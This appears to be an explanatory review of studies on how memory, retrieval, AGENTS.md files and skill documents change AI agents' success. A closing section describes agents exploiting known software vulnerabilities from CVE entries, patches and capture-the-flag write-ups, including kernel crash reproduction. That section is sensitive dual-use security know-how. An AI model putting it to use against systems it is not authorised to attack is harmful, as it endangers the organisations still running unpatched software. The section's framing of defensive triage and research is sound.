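Memory systems extract facts from past conversations or runs, store them, and retrieve a few when needed. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares one such system, Mem0, with giving GPT-5-mini the full conversation history. On LongMemEval, where each history has about 101,600 tokens, accuracy was 82.4% with the full history and 49.0% with Mem0. On LoCoMo, which has shorter conversations, the scores were 92.9% and 57.7%. The gap was much smaller (69.8% to 62.5%) on questions about a user's stable traits and preferences, which are easy to store as separate facts.

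The extracted facts took up about 2,900 tokens, a thirty-fifth of the original. In one conversation, they included the user's interest in art trips but not the dates of two museum visits, so the system couldn't calculate the number of days between them. But providing the full history only helps if the model can use it. GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.2% on LongMemEval with the entire history in its context. With prompt caching and a history of 100,000 tokens, memory cost less than the full history from about the tenth question.

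Fang and colleagues also found that full context generally beat memory systems and standard RAG when all of them used the same Qwen3 model. One memory system did slightly better than full context at 32,000 tokens but worse at greater lengths. In their guessing game, each clue may be needed to exclude a candidate, so losing even a little information can make the answer impossible to deduce.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MINTEVAL*, found the reverse on material whose facts keep changing, such as successive versions of a Wikipedia article. The best memory system averaged 33.4%, against 21.0% for full context. But the answering model could take in only 65,000 tokens, while the Wikipedia histories averaged 195,000. That limit can't fully explain the gap, because most of the memory systems also beat full context on a set of histories of about 300 tokens. Still, across four retrieval and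 memory systems analysed on the Wikipedia questions, the retrieved or stored text contained the necessary evidence only 58.3% of the time. One system did better when it updated its memory less often, probably because each update could overwrite an older fact that a later question needed.

### Learning from past runs

An agent can also retrieve whole runs of earlier tasks. In March 2026, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. They stored complete records of past runs, including observations, actions and some failures, and computed an embedding for each record. For a new task, the system found the most similar records and put up to four in the prompt.

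The tests used two text-based simulations, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for school science. Without additional training, Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion weights, solved 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks without past runs and 64.2% with four. On ScienceWorld, its score rose from 10.4% to 35.2%. The improvement depended on having similar tasks in the collection. On the harder types of household task, the success rate was 65.0% with four past runs from the full collection, but only 7.1% with four runs of easier types.

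Searching for new examples at every step lowered this result from 65.0% to 55.7%. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the agent did worse because the examples that had guided its earlier actions disappeared from the prompt.

They then fine-tuned the model on easy tasks and tested it on hard ones. On ALFWorld, it solved 34.4% of the hard tasks without past runs, 67.2% when it received them only during the test, and 88.5% when its training examples had also included them. The last version had learned to use past runs as well as to do the tasks.

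Most of the stored runs came from a scripted expert, so these results mainly show the value of good demonstrations. In a smaller test, the agent tried each task a second time with only its own first attempt as reference. All 61 first attempts on hard ALFWorld tasks had failed, but reading them still helped the model trained with past runs. On ScienceWorld, reading its own attempts made it do worse.

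### How an early mistake persists

A wrong statement in the context looks much like a correct one, and the model uses it at every later step. Suppose the agent sees two weak readings and writes that the plate reader's lamp may be faulty. Twenty steps later, a summary states that the lamp is faulty. The agent no longer has the original readings, so it has little reason to test the lamp again and may rely on the error for the rest of the task.

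Chen and colleagues found that a guess had come to be treated as a settled fact in 56.7% of the failed runs that ended early and 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. When a summary left out critical information, the share of failed runs in which the agent repeated finished work was 18.2 percentage points higher.

Repeated compaction makes omissions more likely, because each new summary starts from an incomplete one. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is about 35%. The method in *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summaries of summaries by discarding the previous compacted history. Older information survives only if it has influenced the agent's more recent work.

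Stored memories can also go out of date. In one of Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's examples, a user attended yoga classes twice a week and later mentioned going three times. The memory system kept the old number and gave it as the answer.

One remedy is to check a summary before the agent relies on it. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the harness keeps an entry only if its information came from the environment or from memory it had already accepted. This should catch the invented certainty about the lamp, but it would not catch an error that an earlier check let through, since that error now counts as accepted memory.

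Zhang and colleagues' agent can instead go back to an earlier point when it has low confidence in its answer. It discards its later work and resumes from a note about halfway through the run, then from the first note, and finally from the beginning. This raised accuracy from 66.3% to 67.8%. Going back can't help when the agent is confident in a wrong answer.

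## How much documents improve work in specialised fields

Some documents improve an agent's work, some make no difference, and some make it worse. The most useful experiments therefore test the same system on the same tasks with and without the documents.

Let r be the probability that a search finds a useful passage. Let s₁ be the success rate with that passage in the context, s_d the success rate when the context contains only distractors, and s₀ the success rate with no documents at all. The expected gain is

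gain = r · s₁ + (1 − r) · s_d − s₀

In an invented example, an agent's success rate is s₁ = 0.6 with a useful passage, s_d = 0.2 with only distractors and s₀ = 0.3 without searching. If the search finds a useful passage 70% of the time, the gain is 0.42 + 0.06 − 0.30 = 0.18. If it finds one only 20% of the time, the gain is 0.12 + 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.02, so the agent would do slightly better without searching. Retrieval helps here only when r, the chance of finding a useful passage, is above 0.25. It can do harm because distractors lower the success rate from 0.3 to 0.2. If a model ignored every irrelevant passage, s_d would equal s₀ and a bad search would only waste time and money.

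A large gain requires a low s₀ and a high r and s₁. In practice, the model must lack the knowledge, the documents must contain it in a form the agent can find and use, and the model must be able to apply it. Where researchers found no gain, at least one of these conditions was usually not met.

### Formal mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Its shared library, Mathlib, defines thousands of mathematical concepts. Before a theorem can be proved in Lean, its statement has to be translated from ordinary mathematical language, and *Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this. The agent breaks a statement down into the concepts it depends on, and breaks those down in turn until it reaches concepts that Mathlib already defines. It looks these up with a search engine that stays up to date with the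 library. It then writes the missing definitions, using the compiler's error messages to correct its attempts.

To measure what the search added, Wang and colleagues removed it and had the language model recall Mathlib's names from memory. On FATE-X, a set of problems from doctoral exams and research papers, the share of translations that compiled fell from 69% to 61%. The share that both compiled and had the right meaning hardly changed (44% to 43%). But on 14 real conjectures in algebra, the agent succeeded on six (42.9%) with the search and none without it.

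On FATE-X, the agent could often recover from a wrong name, because the compiler reported an unknown identifier and the agent tried another. The conjectures use more specialised concepts, some of which Mathlib doesn't define. Without the search, the model made up definitions and assumed they were already in the library, so it never wrote the missing ones, and everything that depended on them failed. The compiler's error doesn't show whether Mathlib has the concept under another name. To find out, the agent needs access to the current library, because Mathlib changes faster than models are retrained.

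Fourteen problems is a small sample, but a drop from six to zero is unlikely to be chance alone. The search alone was also not enough. With the search but without the full breakdown into concepts, the agent translated one conjecture, and without the compiler's feedback it translated none.

Library definitions also helped with checking finished translations. Wang and colleagues compared two automatic checkers, only one of which received the Mathlib definition of every term. At the more lenient of two settings, the checker with definitions caught 12 of 17 flawed translations and the one without caught 3. One flawed statement used "QuaternionGroup 1" for the quaternion group with eight elements, which Mathlib calls "QuaternionGroup 2". The wrong name looks plausible and refers to a group with four elements.

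### Medicine

The results in medicine are much weaker. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the share of factually correct answers fell by up to 6% and completeness by up to 5%.

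The experts also judged the retrieved passages, which shows where the process failed. Only 22% of the 16 passages per question were relevant, and together they contained 33% of the statements that a correct answer needed. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant passages (49%), and most of the passages it used were irrelevant. In the formula's terms, r was low and distractors did harm. The experts agreed only moderately on which statements were factual, but each expert judged all the answers to a given question, so the comparison is more reliable than the individual scores.

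Kim and colleagues removed irrelevant passages before giving the rest to the model, and rewrote the question as a better search query. On two sets of difficult exam questions, these changes improved Llama's results by 12% and 8.2%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%.

A larger test with less detailed judgements also found little benefit. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, June 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion weights on ten sets of biomedical questions, combining four search methods with four document collections. On the open-ended questions, the best collection raised the average ROUGE-L score by at most 1.2 points. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can score low.

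The one clear exception was BioASQ, where searching PubMed, a database of research abstracts, raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 21.9 to 29.0. Experts wrote the BioASQ questions from PubMed, so the documents matched the questions. A general collection may contain nothing that settles a particular patient's question.

On multiple-choice exams, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% without documents, 80.9% with PubMed and 77.3% with a collection of online exchanges between patients and doctors. When a model already gets five questions in six right, a search can correct few answers, while distracting passages can mislead it on many more. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the models' limited ability to use evidence. The experts' judgements in Kim and colleagues' study suggest that poor retrieval is also a substantial part of the problem.

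Other researchers have found that retrieval improves results on medical exams. Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which it raised accuracy by up to 18%. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports that textbook passages significantly improved results on licensing-exam questions. Its best system rewrote the query and reranked the results, much like Kim and colleagues' repairs. Models trained for medicine used the passages better than general models did. So retrieval can help in medicine, but adding a standard search to a general model does not reliably improve its results.

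### Questions the documents cannot answer

The gain formula counts only successes, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" score the same. The difference matters a great deal to a doctor or a lawyer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately in August 2026, using three commercial retrieval products and GPT-5.4 without retrieval.

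Do Rosario and colleagues collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions and gave every product the same 1,000 pages. When they checked the pages, they found that 18 didn't contain the answer they had been collected for. They kept those 18 questions to test whether a product would decline to answer when it had no source. They asked each product every question three times. The table gives percentages.

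| System | Model | Correct | Declined | Answered although the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 28.6 | 16.0 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8 | 0.2 | 98.1 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 |

Retrieval reduced wrong answers from about 56% to 2–3%. This effect is far larger than in medicine, largely because of the study's design. The questions were about obscure facts that GPT-5.4 mostly didn't know, nearly every answer was in the collection, and the model only had to find and copy it. The result is therefore close to an upper limit on how much retrieval can help.

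When the documents lacked the answer, Gemini's product answered anyway in 53 of 54 trials. It was right in 33 of those 53 (62%), because the model remembered the fact from training. Across all the questions it answered, it was right 97% of the time. The user has no easy way to tell which answers came from the documents. The researchers, do Rosario and colleagues, expect worse results with private documents, where the model can't rely on facts from training, but they didn't test this.

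An answer can be wrong even when it cites sources. CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources in 98% of its wrong answers to questions that its documents covered.

Declining has a cost too. CustomGPT.ai's product also refused 289 times when the collection did contain the answer, usually because its search had returned nothing. To weigh the two kinds of failure, Do Rosario and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus four for a wrong answer. If a system is right with probability p, it can expect

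p − 4 · (1 − p)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. They also gave minus four points for any answer to the 18 unanswerable questions, even a correct one. OpenAI's product came first with an average of 0.86, followed by Gemini's with 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's with 0.77. The most cautious product came last partly because fewer than 2% of the questions were unanswerable. With a collection full of gaps, the order could easily change.

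CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues. They published their records so that others can check the results, and their own product didn't win. They found afterwards that OpenAI's and Gemini's products had been told to decline when the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's had not. Gemini's product almost never followed that instruction. OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's products differed by about one question out of 18, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

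### Software libraries and the form of a document

Unfamiliar software libraries are a good example of where documents help, because a program that uses the wrong function name fails. In an early case from 2023, Coscientist used documentation to correct its robot commands. Researchers have since studied how much the form of the documentation matters.

In *From Knowledge Access to Source Learning*, Fu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an agent study a collection before using it. The agent wrote notes on the main concepts, reread the parts it had covered poorly, and then worked through practice tasks to find gaps in the notes. It had to base every correction on the original documents. During the test, the model received these notes and the passages an ordinary search had found.

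Compared with ordinary retrieval, the notes raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score for choosing the right calls to software libraries from 47.8% to 70.4%, and its score on tasks in a simulated set of apps from 72.0% to 81.5%. These gains come on top of whatever the passages themselves had added. With the older model gpt-oss-120b, the notes raised the score for library calls from 60.3% to 71.8% but slightly lowered the score for the apps, from 30.4% to 27.4%.

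Some of the improvement probably comes from the practice tasks. Another method, which learned from the same tasks without studying the documents in this way, achieved about two thirds of the gain on the library calls, scoring 62.8%. But it did worse than ordinary retrieval on the apps.

The notes also changed as the agent studied, with the share that state when a fact or procedure applies rising from about 30% to 65–82%. The plate reader's warm-up rule is one such condition, and notes that attach it to every measuring command would give it to the agent each time.

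### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file written for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md. It describes the project and explains how to build and test it, and the harness adds it to the context at the start of every task. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones, each with hidden tests to check the solution.

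When the agents wrote the files themselves, their success rate fell by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others. Files from the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the self-written files increased the cost by 20–23%.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most of the files also contained an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner. They mostly repeat what an agent with a search tool can find in the code itself.

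A smaller experiment on three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no improvement in correctness. It could rule out only gains above roughly 10–15 percentage points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. One way of supplying the files did reduce unnecessary test runs.

Both experiments judged success by whether the code worked, so a file that makes an agent follow the team's naming rules could be useful without raising that score. Python is also the language models handle best, and the results might be different for an unusual language or a company's private tools. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

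### Skill documents

A skill is a folder of written instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. The agent opens the folder when it has a task of that type. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks in eight fields, each with skills that people had written or chosen, and tested 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the skills. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

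The success rate rose by 28.8 percentage points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how well training covers each field. Training data includes huge amounts of code, but much less about how to process the output of a particular scientific instrument.

The benefit for an average task outside the benchmark is probably smaller. Li and colleagues rejected tasks for which the skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average benefit. The most effective skills also included details of the file format that the automatic tests expected, so an agent without the skill might do the work correctly and still fail because of a label or format, as on CL-bench. The study also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

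Compact skill documents raised the success rate by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than those with one to three. These comparisons are between different tasks, so length may not be the whole cause.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the agents did worse with the skills. In some cases, the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked. In others, it replaced a better method the model would have used by default, or directed the agent to software it couldn't get to work. The instructions were usually correct in principle but didn't specify when to do something simpler.

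Agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. They sometimes didn't find the documents they had written, and some of those documents contained confidently stated errors. There is little reason to expect this method to help much, because a model that writes down what it already knows adds no new information.

Automatically written skills can work if the agent learns something while writing them. In *Skill∞* (2026), a method that starts with a generic document and improves it step by step reached a 60.7% success rate on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills that the agent wrote without such improvement. The model presumably learns what it didn't know at the start from the results of earlier attempts.

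All these tests provided suitable skills for each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested more realistic conditions, first having agents choose which skills to load and then having them search for skills in a collection of 34,000. The benefit shrank substantially as conditions became more realistic. A skill that works well when provided may therefore add little if the agent has to find it first.

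### Whether stronger models need documents less

A stronger model needs documents less often, but it can still gain more from them than a weaker model because it may use them much better. Suppose a stronger model raises s₀ in the invented example from 0.3 to 0.5, s₁ from 0.6 to 0.9 and s_d from 0.2 to 0.4. With r = 0.7, the formula gives a gain of 0.63 + 0.12 − 0.50 = 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the weaker model.

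SkillsBench offers a way to check this with real models. The table divides the 18 combinations of model and harness into three equal groups by their success rate without skills. The last column gives the average share of failures that adding skills eliminated.

| Group | Without skills, % | With skills, % | Gain, points | Failures eliminated, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest six | 45.0 | 58.4 | 13.4 | 24.7 |
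| Middle six | 33.2 | 52.4 | 19.2 | 28.9 |
| Lowest six | 23.5 | 40.8 | 17.2 | 23.1 |

The strongest group gained the fewest points, but the skills eliminated about the same share of failures in that group as in the weakest. Across all 18 combinations, the correlation between the success rate without skills and the gain is −0.03, so there is practically no linear relationship. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a very weak model that gained just 4.1 points, changes the correlation to −0.33, which is still too weak to establish a trend with 17 data points.

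Comparisons between related models in the same harness also give mixed results. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7, but it gained less from having them (8.4 points against 11.1). GPT-5.5, however, gained more than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini (15.8 points against 11.5). The harness can matter as much as the model, since Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands.

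In an earlier edition of SkillsBench, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, documents raised the average score by 16.2 points from a base of 24.3%. In the later edition, they raised it by 16.6 points from a base almost ten points higher. The tasks and models changed between editions, so this is only a loose comparison, but it doesn't suggest that better models are making the documents unnecessary.

The medical studies also leave it unclear whether documents help small models more than large ones. Kim and colleagues' repairs helped the small Llama model more than GPT-4o. But in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, searching PubMed lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average score by 1.9 points and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's by 0.5.

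The claim that stronger models need documents less is most plausible for established public knowledge, such as medical textbooks, which later models have probably learned better. Even then, an agent has to recognise when its own knowledge is enough, and Tang and colleagues note that models judge this poorly. A stronger model has no such advantage with new or private information, such as the laws of CL-bench's fictional country, which it couldn't guess from general ability.

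## What agents gain from reference material on software vulnerabilities

New information is useful to a model no matter how strong it is, and computer security produces a lot of it. By March 2026, the public list of known software flaws had more than 337,000 entries and was growing by about 248 a day, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*. An agent that reads an entry can help companies repair the flaw, or help someone attack those that haven't yet.

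### What is public and why

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its owner doesn't want, such as reveal private data. An exploit is a program or series of actions that uses the flaw. People who find a vulnerability usually tell the software's maker first, so the maker can write a fix, called a patch. Many vulnerabilities then get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, with an identifier and a short description. The US National Vulnerability Database adds structured details, and platforms such as GitHub publish advisories.

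Defenders need all of this information. A hospital that runs a thousand programs can't know that one of them is dangerous unless somebody publishes its name and the affected versions. With open-source software, the patch is public too. It shows which lines of code changed and usually comes with a commit message describing the change.

Security training produces another kind of document, the capture-the-flag write-up. In a capture-the-flag task, the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. After a competition, players write up and publish their solutions, and students learn from them.

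### A 2024 test with and without the description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built isolated copies of systems with 15 known vulnerabilities and had a GPT-4 agent attack each one five times. With the CVE description, the agent succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 (87%), though only 40% of single attempts succeeded. Without the description, it succeeded on one (7%). Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of them even with the description.

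An agent without the description must both find the flaw and exploit it. The description provides most of what the agent needs to find the flaw, so the gap between 87% and 7% mainly measures the value of being told where the flaw is. In the gain formula, r was 1 because the agent received the right document without having to search for it.

The description seems to have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. Without it, the agent identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. It probably had several guesses about what was wrong and no way to tell which deserved more effort.

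Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of them, so it was not simply repeating old exploits. However, the agent could search the web, so it may have used a description to find more detailed accounts of the same flaw.

Fifteen cases are too few for a precise result. A standard 95% interval runs from about 62% to 96% with the description and from 1% to 30% without it, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. The sample may also exaggerate the benefit. Fang and colleagues left out vulnerabilities they couldn't reproduce, in some cases because the CVE description was vague, so the remaining cases likely have better descriptions than average.

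### Write-ups of other exercises

Write-ups of other exercises are a harder test of retrieval than a CVE entry describing the flaw the agent has to exploit, because the write-ups can help only by analogy.

In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested a system of the same name on 200 capture-the-flag tasks from CSAW, a student competition. They gathered 1,298 write-ups for it to search and left out everything from CSAW, so the agent couldn't look up a solution. CRAKEN adds retrieval to D-CIPHER, an earlier agent in which a planner assigns subtasks to other agents. It turns each subtask into a query, searches the write-ups and gives the agent a short hint. Along the way, a model checks whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether it supports the hint and whether the hint answers the query. If a check fails, CRAKEN tries again, in most cases with a reworded query.

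| Model | Solved without write-ups (D-CIPHER), % | Solved with write-ups (CRAKEN), % | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0 | 21.0 | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.5 | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 11.5 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5 | 11.5 | −4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −2 |

With the write-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved four more of the 200 tasks, a gain of two percentage points, and GPT-4.1 solved four fewer. Across all five models, the total rose from 127 to 129 solved tasks in 1,000 attempts. The paper's main text gives one result for each setup, without repeated runs or error bars. If two independent runs of 200 tasks both had a true success rate of 20%, their scores would typically differ by about four points by chance. Using the same tasks in both runs reduces this difference somewhat, but a two-point gain is still too small to show that the write-ups helped.

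Shao and colleagues then varied the documents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a knowledge graph, which maps the relations between things mentioned in the write-ups, raised the score to 22%. Replacing the write-ups with 4,656 general code examples gave 17.5%, and replacing them with 135 attack payloads (ready-made pieces of attack code) gave 16%. Combining all three collections gave the lowest score, 15.5%, even though the agent could still retrieve the write-ups. The extra documents probably distracted it, but the drop from 21% to 15.5% is a difference of 11 tasks in single runs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

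The search was hard. Only 43.8% of retrieved documents passed the system's own relevance check, and 72.7% of the drafted hints failed its check for support in the documents. The timing of the hints may also matter, since the score was 17% when they went to the planner instead of the agents doing the subtasks.

Shao and colleagues also report that CRAKEN used 25–30% more of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, but this wider variety led to few additional solutions.

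### Larger gains in CTFAgent and xOffense

Papers on two other systems from 2025 report much larger improvements. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CTFAgent, which solved 73 of the 100 tasks in the InterCode-CTF set, while the baseline agent solved 39. On the same 200 CSAW tasks that CRAKEN attempted, CTFAgent solved 18 and the baseline solved 8.

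CTFAgent also had better tools than the baseline, so retrieval accounts for only part of the improvement. Without retrieval, it solved 59 of the InterCode-CTF tasks and 13 of the CSAW tasks. Retrieval added 14 InterCode-CTF tasks and five CSAW tasks. CRAKEN gained almost as many CSAW tasks, four, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CTFAgent's percentage gain on CSAW is much larger because it started from 13 solved tasks and CRAKEN started from 38.

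The gain is probably larger on InterCode-CTF because its tasks are easier. Without retrieval, CTFAgent found a valid approach to 76 tasks but completed only 59. With retrieval, it found an approach to 82 and completed 73, so the documents helped more with carrying out an approach than with finding one. Ji and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they tested models on nearly 4,000 security questions. The models did well when they could choose the answer from a list, but poorly when they had to work out which knowledge applied to a situation. A write-up may help by reminding the model of something it already knows.

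The two studies also differ in how they guarded against leaked solutions. CRAKEN's collection contained nothing from the tested competition. CTFAgent's documents came from a search of more than 700 competitions, and if they included write-ups of the tested tasks, some of the gain would come from copying. Ji and colleagues ran each task only once and note that poor retrieval sometimes misled the agent.

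A stronger model helped about as much as the documents did. Ji and colleagues gave o1-preview the 27 InterCode-CTF tasks that the original model had not solved, and it solved 11, though the original model might also have solved a few on a second attempt.

The third system, xOffense, mostly tests fine-tuning rather than access to documents. Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on security material, including write-ups for more than 1,000 practice machines. The fine-tuned model solved 24 of 33 tasks, compared with 10 for the original. Over five runs, the fine-tuned model also completed 61% of all attempted subtasks, compared with 23% for the original. Because these gains come from fine-tuning, they don't show what the model would gain from reading the write-ups during a task.

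| System | What changed | Tasks in the test | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAKEN, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Retrieval of write-ups | 200 | 38 | 42 |
| CTFAgent, CSAW | Retrieval of knowledge from write-ups | 200 | 13 | 18 |
| CTFAgent, InterCode-CTF | Retrieval of knowledge from write-ups | 100 | 59 | 73 |
| xOffense | Fine-tuning on security material | 33 | 10 | 24 |

Fine-tuning on such material doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Cisco, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to draft exploits. Its average score on a 26-point scale rose from 6.6 to 9.4 for one type of vulnerability but fell from 13.5 to 10.2 for another.

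### How much the document has to contain

Fang and colleagues compared the full CVE description with no description at all. Two studies from 2026 tested steps in between.

Chen and colleagues gave 17 models six amounts of information about 68 vulnerabilities. The smallest was the CVE description alone. Larger versions added the identifier, details from the National Vulnerability Database, a security advisory and related material from GitHub. Adding the database details to the description and identifier improved the models' performance substantially. The gains then levelled off, presumably because the additional documents mostly repeated the same facts.

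GPT-5.2 assigned these scores by comparing each draft with a published exploit on eight criteria, several of which concern safety and clear documentation. Nobody ran the exploits, so the scores are not success rates. The best model, o3, averaged 17.0 out of 26 for one type of vulnerability, but only 3.0 out of 5 for how precisely the draft targeted the flaw. GPT-5 averaged just 4.1 out of 26, which probably reflects its caution more than its ability, since it had refused most such requests in early tests. The published exploits may also have been in some models' training data.

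*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran its agents' output against 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on everything from phones to cloud servers. For each vulnerability, an agent with no internet access received the patch and its commit message, and had to make the unpatched kernel crash. A crash proves that the flaw is real and that a program can reach it, but an attacker would need more work to take control of a machine.

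| Model | Patch and message, % | Patch only, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning setting | 56 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning setting | 47 | 36 |

The agent can see from the patch alone which code to examine, and that was often enough. The programmer's message raised the stronger setup's success rate by another 17 percentage points, but how much it helped depended on its content. Removing the message made no overall difference to that setup for the 13 vulnerabilities whose message didn't mention a problem that anyone could trigger. The success rate fell by 19 points for the 79 whose message mentioned such a problem but didn't explain how to trigger it. It fell by 25 points for the remaining eight, whose messages included an explanation, but that is a difference of only two vulnerabilities.

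Pu and colleagues also repeated the 56% run unchanged, which the capture-the-flag studies did not do. The second run scored 52%, with eleven vulnerabilities solved only the first time and seven only the second. Removing the messages had a much more one-sided effect, with 23 successes lost and six gained, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The repeat is also relevant to interpreting CRAKEN's result, because an identical system's score changed by four points on 100 tasks.

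Memory of the training data explains little of the agent's success. The stronger setup reproduced 58.6% of the vulnerabilities patched before its training data ended and 52.4% of those patched later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the debugger, which lets the agent inspect a running kernel, also made little difference, lowering the success rate by at most one percentage point.

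Documents can also mislead an agent. In one case, the patch and its message mentioned one part of the kernel, but the flaw damaged a related part that neither named. The agent spent its effort on the part it had read about and failed in every setup. The agent never reproduced 13 of the vulnerabilities that had a human explanation, and it failed on eight of those because it had misunderstood the cause.

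### When models find the flaws themselves

The 7% that GPT-4 achieved without a description is now badly out of date. Chen and colleagues report that newer models have found previously unknown vulnerabilities. A system built on o3 found one in 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 then found 22 in Firefox, and Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of many types. Models like these can begin an attack on some software without needing a CVE entry.

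Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks. In Anthropic's work with Mozilla, which develops Firefox, hundreds of runs costing about $4,000 in total produced only two successful exploits. By contrast, GPT-4 in 2024 could exploit most of the flaws it was told about but could find few of them on its own. Part of the difference is that a modern browser is much harder to attack than most of the programs in the 2024 test. Agents' abilities are also improving quickly. Chen and colleagues write that Mythos Preview can reportedly combine several vulnerabilities in one attack.

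A model that can find flaws has less need of descriptions, but they still save it work. Even a model that has found 22 flaws in a large program may not have found one in the system an attacker wants to enter. A CVE entry lets it identify a flaw in every system that still runs the affected version, with almost no effort. Public records may matter most for weaker models. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, small models also improved when given more information, though they remained far behind the best.

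None of these discoveries came from a test that compared the same model with and without a CVE description. They show that the success rate without documents has risen, but the rate with documents may have risen too. It is therefore unclear how much a CVE entry helps a 2026 model.

### What defenders gain from the same documents

Each discovery also creates more documents. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it writes a patch and usually publishes an entry. Everyone who uses the software then has to decide how urgently to install the patch. About 248 new entries appear each day, so no organisation can treat them all as emergencies.

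Reproducing a vulnerability helps with triage, which means deciding which flaws to fix first. If an agent can make a company's version of a program crash, the company knows that the flaw affects that version and has some idea of how serious the flaw is. The same test can check a repair, because an input that crashes the old version should not crash the repaired one. Agents can also help locate the cause of a flaw and write the patch. The US research agency DARPA has held a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to develop systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically.

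Agents have made it much faster to reproduce kernel vulnerabilities. SyzDirect, an earlier method that automatically generates huge numbers of test inputs, reproduced 42 of 100 and took an average of 11.7 hours when it succeeded. Pu and colleagues' agent reproduced 57 of the 85 vulnerabilities from that set that they could still test, in an average of 17 minutes. Each attempt cost about two dollars, so a company could test many of the patches it receives before deciding which to install first.

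Attackers gain the same speed, and they benefit from the delay before users install a patch. A patch for the Linux kernel first appears in the main version. Maintainers then adapt it for older versions, and companies such as phone makers adapt it again for their own versions. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that this often takes dozens of days. Attackers can study the public patch during that time, and some have exploited the delay in real attacks.

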